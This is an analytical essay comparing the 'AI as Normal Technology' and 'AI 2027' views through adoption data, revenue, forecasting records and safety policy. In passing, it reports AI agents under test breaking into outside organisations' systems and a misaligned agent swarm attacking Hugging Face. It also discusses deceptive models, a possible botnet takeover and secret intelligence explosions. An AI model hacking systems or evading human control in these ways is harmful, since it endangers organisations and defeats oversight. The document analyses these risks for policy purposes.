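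In *New Paper*, their account of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that poor reliability may help explain why agents have had so little economic effect. They acknowledge that extending the trend in a straight line would give perfect reliability within three years, but they expect slower progress, with going from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they think agents need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering. If each tenfold cut in errors takes three years, an agent at 90% today would reach 99.999% in 12 years. That is slow for anyone expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027, but much shorter than the several decades Narayanan and Kapoor forecast. The reorganisation of work would have to account for most of those decades.

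### The AI Futures Project's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay cites about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The essay also cites a sepsis-detection tool that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace.

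The AI Futures Project replies that people have adopted AI without going through these institutions. A hospital needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can just type it into a chatbot. In one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, that people can fit it into their work without their employer redesigning anything.

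The reply's larger point is that only AI companies, governments and armed forces matter as adopters at the start. AI companies have skilled users and little regulation to slow them down. If they used AI to build superintelligence, that system could help remove other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. The project doubts that self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit on the pace of progress. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars' two decades may only show how much data AI needed at the time. The project also denies that its forecast requires a discontinuity.

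In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a bank decides whether a model can access its payment system, however good the model is. They add that many of these limits *should* lie outside the AI.

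The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can improve itself without any law being repealed or drug trial being finished. But outside limits last only as long as people keep them in place, and a bank whose rivals have let AI make payments will feel pressure to do the same. The political scientist Yascha Mounk raised a related objection when he interviewed Narayanan in 2026, which was that existing companies may find it hard to reorganise, but new ones could build themselves around AI from the start. New companies would still need customers, licences and often premises, so they would shorten the delay but not remove it. How much they shorten it depends on the industry, since a new software company can probably be set up far sooner than a new hospital.

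### What firms report

Narayanan's World Bank slides match each stage with a suitable kind of evidence: methods with benchmarks, products with experiments on how much they help users, early adoption with surveys, and the reorganisation of work with economic statistics. So a benchmark can't show that work is changing, nor can an adoption survey show that methods have stalled.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and around 10% said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to about 18%. Eight months later it had reached 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That is an increase of about a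 fifth on the new question. The rise from 10% to 22% doesn't show that adoption more than doubled in about a year, because the two figures come from different questions.

At a rate of four percentage points every eight months, the share would reach half of all businesses in early 2031. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because most businesses still reported no AI use more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. But the survey counts a florist who drafts one advertisement with a chatbot the same as a bank that runs thousands of AI agents. It may also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone, like the doctors in the AI Futures Project's example.

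Hours of use give a better idea of how much work involves AI than the share of people who use it. The slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Assuming that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive, this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures are over two years old, but they still show that a large share of the population can use a technology for only a small share of working hours.

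### What customers pay

Revenue growth suggests the opposite. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it at nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters cited a single source who said Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). This sourcing makes the latest figures for both companies uncertain, but even much lower ones would be remarkable growth.

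Revenue captures heavy use that a yes-or-no survey misses, but it measures what customers will pay for AI rather than what they gain from it. A company may buy AI as an experiment or because its competitors have, and some customers are AI start-ups that are losing money themselves. Still, sales have grown far faster than the share of businesses that use AI, so much of the growth probably comes from existing customers using it more. That fits the AI Futures Project's claim that the most eager adopters determine the pace.

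If both reports are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, only about a tenth of one per cent of world output. If their revenue kept tripling every year for four more years, it would reach about $11 trillion, close to a tenth of today's world output, and it would be very hard to keep calling the spread of AI slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that revenue growth will slow well before then, when the companies run out of customers who can use AI without reorganising. Revenue is therefore one of the better tests of the disagreement over the next few years.

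### Code written and software released

AI's economic effects should appear first in programming, because programmers adopted AI early and AI is good at their work. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that compared how much people coded with how much software they produced. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

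Taken at face value, the first two figures mean that each release now involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may improve the software, but some may be rework or code for projects that nobody finishes.

Narayanan explains this kind of gap by saying that people do most cognitive work in three layers. He told Mounk that about a third of a software engineer's job is deciding what to build, a third is writing and fixing the code, and a third is delivering it, which includes checking it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI made writing and fixing code instant and the rest stayed the same, an engineer could finish 50% more work. The 30% rise in releases is within that limit. Narayanan also says that AI already writes most code while the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps a little more slowly than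 before.

This is the strongest economic evidence for Narayanan's view, because it shows a bottleneck forming in an industry where AI is both capable and popular. It doesn't show that the bottleneck will last, since better AI could take over much of the checking and perhaps some of the deciding. The study's measures could also miss the change he imagines. If teams start making software for their own use, nobody will publish or download it, and release counts will look flat while the industry reorganises. Those counts also exclude code that AI companies write for their own research.

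### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen track employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they report that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations was 19% below that of their peers.

A gap of that size can open without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company has 100 junior staff, and 25 of them leave or are promoted in a year. If it hires only six replacements, it ends the year with 81. The people who lose out are graduates it never hired, so there are no mass layoffs to make the news. But a company might also hire fewer juniors because borrowing has become expensive or because it hired too many a few years earlier. Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI rules out causes that affect both equally, but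 not a slump that hits software companies hardest.

If AI is the main cause, the result counts against the view that noticeable effects on employment are decades away. The lack of wider displacement fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Perhaps AI can do much of what a junior employee does under supervision but little of what the supervisor does. Older workers would then be safe until AI could make decisions and deliver results as well as carry out tasks. A sign of that change would be the gap spreading to people in their thirties.

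### What slow adoption can't show

These figures describe models that companies have released, often older ones, because customers take months to build a new model into their work. If an AI company finished a system in January that could do all of the company's research, the share of businesses using AI in June would be much the same as if the company had failed. The figures for coding and hiring would barely differ either.

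Evidence that is almost equally likely whether a claim is true or false should hardly change anyone's confidence in the claim. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that some company is close to automating AI research. She then learns that only 22% of businesses use AI, a result she considers 80% likely if a company is close and 90% likely if none is. Her estimate should fall from 30% to about 28%. Business adoption has little connection to progress within AI companies. For example, METR estimated in its report that progress at Anthropic had doubled during roughly the same period in which business adoption rose by four percentage points.

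Adoption affects AI capability because it helps fund research. AI companies pay for chips partly from sales and partly with money from investors who expect more sales, so research would slow if customers were disappointed for long. Revenue is now rising quickly, so a lack of money isn't slowing research much. If sales stalled, the slowdown would take time to appear, because a company that already had the chips it needed could keep going for a while.

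Some harms also don't require broad adoption. One criminal group with one capable model can attack thousands of companies that have never bought an AI product. In several incidents in 2026, autonomous agents that AI companies were still testing broke into outside organisations' computers. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule that risks arise at deployment covers these incidents only if "deployment" includes tests inside a laboratory, and under that definition most of the delays they describe disappear.

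Poor reliability gives little protection against cyberattacks by AI agents. A hospital can't use an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but an attacker can use one that fails 19 times in 20. If the agent tries 100 similar targets and the attempts are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of breaking into at least one. Slow organisational change can even help the attacker, because a hospital that takes years to replace its record system also takes a long time to fix the system's security flaws.

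## How earlier forecasts of AI progress turned out

Some predictions about AI can now be checked against what happened. They test expectations about pace more directly than adoption figures do, because forecasters had to say in advance what AI would do and when. However, most of the questions with known answers were about events only a few years ahead, and almost none were about takeoff.

### The 2022 tournament

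By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts. Three of the questions were about how well language models would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

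| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The specialists had considered each of the four outcomes two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. Multiplying those ratios together would exaggerate the specialists' advantage, because all four results may reflect a single surprise about how fast language models would improve.

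Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the superforecasters made up for their worse forecasts on AI with better ones on subjects such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. These differences in accuracy arose because the superforecasters had expected less change in both fields. Their good general record is therefore weak support for assuming that AI will change slowly.

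Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but didn't clearly beat the trend rule. These results mildly support extrapolating AI progress, though the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

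### AI 2027 compared with events

Kokotajlo and his co-authors made specific predictions in their scenario *AI 2027* so that they could check them later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

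The 65% depends on how one averages the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which forecast one uses, because the team had published a graph with an error. The horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph but 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind it.

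Progress can be slower than in the scenario and still faster than its authors expected. The scenario has AI matching the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. That is still earlier than Lifland's own median for the milestone, which was 2030 according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

*AI 2027* scored worst on its prediction of how much AI would speed up research. Second Thoughts first reported that the speed-up had reached only 17% of the predicted gain. In comments on that post, Kokotajlo explained that most of the shortfall came from the starting point. As a hypothetical example, the team might have thought that AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and predicted 1.5 times by early 2026, then later decided that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.25. Measured from the original starting point,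 the speed-up would have risen by 0.05 instead of 0.30, or 17% of the predicted gain. The rise from the corrected starting point would be 0.20, or 67% of the predicted gain. Lifland described the same 17% figure as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account.

AI Futures Project says the starting estimate of the speed-up was too high partly because METR had not yet published its experiment on experienced programmers, which found that they took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools. The corrected slope makes the forecast look better than the 17% figure does, but the error still matters because the speed-up drives the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*, and *AI 2027* misjudged how large it was at the time of writing.

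One wrong input also spoiled Cotra's 2020 forecast of when companies would be able to afford to train transformative AI. According to a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Her figure came mainly from a paper about matching AlexNet, an old image-recognition network. Matching it had become easy, and progress on harder tasks was much faster.

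### The grades since then

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and put progress at roughly 70–90% of its pace. Some of the rise from 65% comes from a change in the questions, as the team had dropped its old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had turned out much too high.

The team thought the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but that its account of mid-2026 had not. In the mid-2026 account, China merges its AI projects and leading American companies secure themselves against well-resourced criminal hackers, but the team saw little sign of either. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how much public attention it predicted AI would receive, although the team suspects that the survey it used is a poor measure of this.

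METR's report on Anthropic then changed the assessment of the research speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast by November, which would put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is higher, at 1.9, but it covers only software research. If software accounts for half of all progress, that would make overall progress only 1.45 times as fast.

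The update gives no new overall grade. The five-month lead depends on METR's central estimate, and at the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be smaller than the scenario predicted. Still, the least accurate part of the forecast for 2025 may have become too cautious within a year.

It surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's estimates, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4%. In August Kokotajlo had felt somewhat more confident because three methods of predicting when coding would be automated gave him nearly the same date. But that agreement was weaker evidence because he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced such choices.

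### How timelines have moved

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys, and the date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. They note that asking about the same milestone in a different way can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. A change between surveys that ask the same question is therefore much more informative than a date from a single survey.

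In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a standing panel of experts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date for this is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, so the experts see roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts, as they did in 2022. The institute has said that recent test scores suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

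Sarma and colleagues say that by 2025, forecasts for the two best-known AGI questions on the website Metaculus had gone from about 50 years away to about five, or around 2030. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for the more demanding milestone, so that forecast seems to have moved later by a couple of years.

The AI Futures team's timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

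Part of that change came from new data on time horizons, and part from judgement. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That shortened his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he assumed. In November, everyone who wrote the latest update had forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is a higher bar than automated coding, so their expectations moved by more than the difference between the dates.

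| Forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test and several exams and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A stronger system that can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
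| AI Futures, November 2026 | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

Definitions explain only some of this spread. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant in 2030. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, which the team made explicit only in August. But the team gives a 35–65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028, while the median date for the panel's milestone, which is no harder, is more than 20 years later. The panel answered before METR's report, and its next round will show how much the report matters to people outside the AI safety community.

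The November dates are unusually early even within the AI safety community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most members still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people who shortened their timelines in November were reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months before.

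### Test scores and real-world effects

The tournament and the first grading of the research speed-up suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its effects on the world. Other forecasts fit this pattern too. Kokotajlo, for example, acknowledged that AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared in his 2021 scenario.

*AI 2027* and a public survey on AI progress in 2025 both overestimated that year's scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench and underestimated AI companies' revenue. According to AI Futures Project, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best was 81%. But they predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue, as Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, discusses. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for OpenAI, slightly below the actual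 figure of about $20 billion. For 2026, it forecast that the leading company would reach $55 billion a year, and press reports in the summer and autumn put both OpenAI and Anthropic above that.

The timing of the forecasts may explain more than the rule does. The tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared, whereas the forecasters for 2025 had just watched two years of steep gains on programming tests and may have overcorrected. Many of them were also interested in AI because they expected it to move fast, while the superforecasters of 2022 were generalists.

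Separating tasks by how easily someone can check the result may also help. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it is a half to a third as long as on METR's. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore manage about 240 hours on the easy-to-check tasks and four to six on the company tasks. A single forecast for "programming" could be far too low for easy-to-check tasks while being somewhat too high for the work inside AI companies.

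### Short-term accuracy and takeoff

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the risks this century. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the early questions is therefore little help in deciding whose views on takeoff to trust.

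People who disagree about takeoff often expect much the same things before it begins. *AI 2027* describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and an explosion afterwards, so accurate predictions for 2025 are little evidence about the explosion. Second Thoughts wrote that the rival views make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence would appear earlier, though it would need careful interpretation, and Second Thoughts softened the claim to say that the predictions don't differ *much*.

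Forecasting takeoff may also require a different skill, because it involves conditional questions, such as how long superintelligence would take if AI could already do all AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, they did significantly worse. Nobody yet knows how far their success carries over to less conventional questions, and human forecasters have hardly any record on takeoff either.

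Long-range predictions also take time to test. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight major predictions from an essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It rates the other four as open or too early to grade.

The research speed-up is the best early test so far, because people who expect a fast takeoff predict that it will grow, while those who expect lasting bottlenecks predict that it will stall. METR's estimate is some evidence for the first view, but it covers one company over a short period, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind it. A second measurement in 2027, at more than one company, would be more useful than another dozen resolved forecasting questions about test scores.

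The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he has said so, the specialists will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the result will barely separate the two groups, because they gave that outcome 91% and 99% respectively.

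## Policies proposed and adopted under different expectations

Governments and companies have to choose policies before anyone knows whose forecasts are right. People who expect fast change mostly want to slow AI development and supervise the companies more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change, would rather make society better at coping with whatever effects AI has. They think some measures designed for a fast takeoff would do harm if change turns out to be slow.

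### Slowing down

In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense then, because nobody could have used the time well. He argues that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling models that can. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models, before AI reaches critical levels of ability, would greatly reduce the risk. Smith, by contrast, expects an explosion to outpace safety research no matter how many years of it come first.

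Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. He says AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents also convinced him that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

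His plan starts by placing outside evaluators in each AI company, with the same access as employees. They would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Bank supervisors sometimes work among a bank's staff in a similar way. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements are legally difficult, so governments would have to help. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

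Verification is easier while building the best models takes enormous computing clusters. Such clusters would be hard to hide, since each can contain up to hundreds of thousands of leading-edge chips, according to *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by the policy researcher Helen Toner. She thinks features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China, after much more technical work. But inspectors who count chips learn little about how efficiently researchers use them. If most of the acceleration in AI progress comes from better software, a country could obey a limit on chips and still advance quickly.

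Instead of a treaty, some strategists would have each power threaten to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres, to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. This doesn't require trust, but it works only if each side notices the bid in time. A fast takeoff inside one company might be over before a foreign intelligence service recognised it.

In November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. He also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions protect the lead that allows American companies to slow down, but they give China a reason to suspect that the slowdown is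 meant to keep it behind.

### Resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic measures or technical breakthroughs. They want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, which might mean paying for better data on how people use AI or for research on whether a feared attack is possible. They also want governments to make resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source, their main approach to catastrophic risks. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

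Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to support useful adoption of AI. They object to restricting access to powerful models because restrictions leave a few companies or agencies in control of the technology and can weaken defence. For example, a criminal who has stolen the best model can use it to find holes in a water company's systems, while the company itself can't get the model to check for them. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they expect its main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and drastic controls to make matters much worse.

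The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* supports this objection with the history of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Enforcement was at least partly feasible because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is scarce. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they matter much more for training a model than for copying one.

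People can support both resilience and restrictions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on development, which become less practical as more developers can build advanced AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against indefinite limits on who may use a model, but weaker against outside evaluators, because an evaluator in Anthropic's offices doesn't stop a water company from using Claude. Resilience takes years to build, so replacing the software in a country's hospitals and power stations is a poor plan if the danger arrives in 2027. Backups help a hospital recover from an attack, but they would do little against an AI that could outwit the people restoring them.

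### Commitments triggered by a capability

One option is to agree now on what to do if AI gains a particular ability. A company names the ability, the test for it and the safeguards it will need, and promises to stop training or releasing models that have it until those safeguards are in place. Someone who expects the ability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both support this, since the second person thinks the promise will barely restrict the company for decades.

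According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to pass a law barring companies from training or deploying models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also propose that companies show they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

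These commitments fail if a model can pass a threshold between one test and the next. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and then needs six months to build the safeguards. It needs a warning level that its models reach at least a year before they become dangerous. If the length of task the models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so the warning level should be an eighth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to two months, the length grows 64-fold in a year, and a model that passes the same warning level just after one test could be dangerous by the next, six months later.

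The company could set the warning level at a sixty-fourth from the start. But then models that are nowhere near dangerous would trigger it, and anyone who expects slow progress would call that a false alarm. So people who disagree about pace can agree on the form of the commitment and still disagree about where to set the warning level.

Applying a threshold also depends on someone being willing to say that a model has crossed it. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had passed the company's early warning level for automated research. Anthropic did not say until November that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These may be different thresholds, but the four months between July and November are about one doubling at the recent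 rate.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner's design is meant to address misuse by criminals and terrorists. She starts from the fact that an AI ability that is expensive at first soon becomes cheap. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. To keep such an ability from everyone forever, a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. It would be like controlling nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for one kept shrinking until any large garden contained enough.

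Toner recommends preparing during the "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do and when the necessary AI is widely available. To prepare for cyberattacks, a country could train the companies that run its power and water systems, build defensive software with the best models, and plan how to recover from a large attack. To prepare for biological attacks, it could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these ideas as a sketch.

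Companies can lengthen a buffer by keeping their newest models private, so that free equivalents appear months or years later. Better testing can also lengthen it by showing earlier that an ability is coming. Toner approves of trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thinks the buffer has already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Faster progress shortens the buffer between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its spread to attackers, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a model that can help a beginner attack a power grid costs $1 billion to train at first, and a criminal group can spend $10 million. If the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year, the group can afford to train one after about 4.2 years. If software improves twice as fast, so that the cost falls to a ninth each year, the group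 can afford it after only 2.1 years. If testers take a year to establish what the model can do, defenders have 3.2 years left at the slower rate and 1.1 at the faster one, about two-thirds less.

The buffer can also disappear suddenly if someone steals the model or finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner discusses the second possibility and acknowledges that her plan has limits. She is pessimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of AI. She also doesn't offer buffers as an answer to AI takeover, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

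### The joint essay

In July 2025, several people from both camps met at a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Its authors are Narayanan and Kapoor; Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*; and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

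All of them accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. They expect that until then, workers whose tasks AI takes over can probably switch to other tasks. They also expect AI research to speed up but "not dramatically so", because when AI automates one part of the research, another part will become the bottleneck. They agree that strong AGI built and deployed within ten years would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in such a world their framework would have failed or stopped being useful.

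They agree on a surprising amount of policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never rely on alignment as the only defence.
- AI should not have independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Companies should disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test models during and after training, and protect whistleblowers.
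- Governments should hire people who can evaluate AI and follow what the industry is doing.
- Useful AI products should spread through the economy, partly because defenders need them.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should look out for one.

Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement with *AI 2027* does not extend to strong AGI. *AI 2027* predicts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade and that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it will have to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace of progress. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

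This difference leads to a disagreement about control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment one useful safeguard among several. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but they expect the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, so they consider solving alignment essential. The essay takes no position on whether anyone should pause or slow AI development, probably the question on which the two camps would have found it hardest to agree.

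### How its predictions fared in 2026

The joint forecast's predictions about AI test scores have held up well. All six authors thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat human experts on the main benchmarks of 2025, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026, ahead of that schedule or close to it, GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software, though it scored far lower with the standard version.

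The authors also expected AI to keep failing at simple errands, and none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. The Princeton reliability study fits this so far, since even the most reliable agent it tested was inconsistent on many tasks, but it doesn't cover the autumn's strongest models.

The essay's expectations about research have proved less accurate. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, and Constantin reports that Anthropic now accepts the word "dramatically" to describe the acceleration. The essay gave no number for a dramatic acceleration, and METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the earlier speed would hardly count as one. Even so, METR's central estimate of a doubling within a year is more than the essay led readers to expect.

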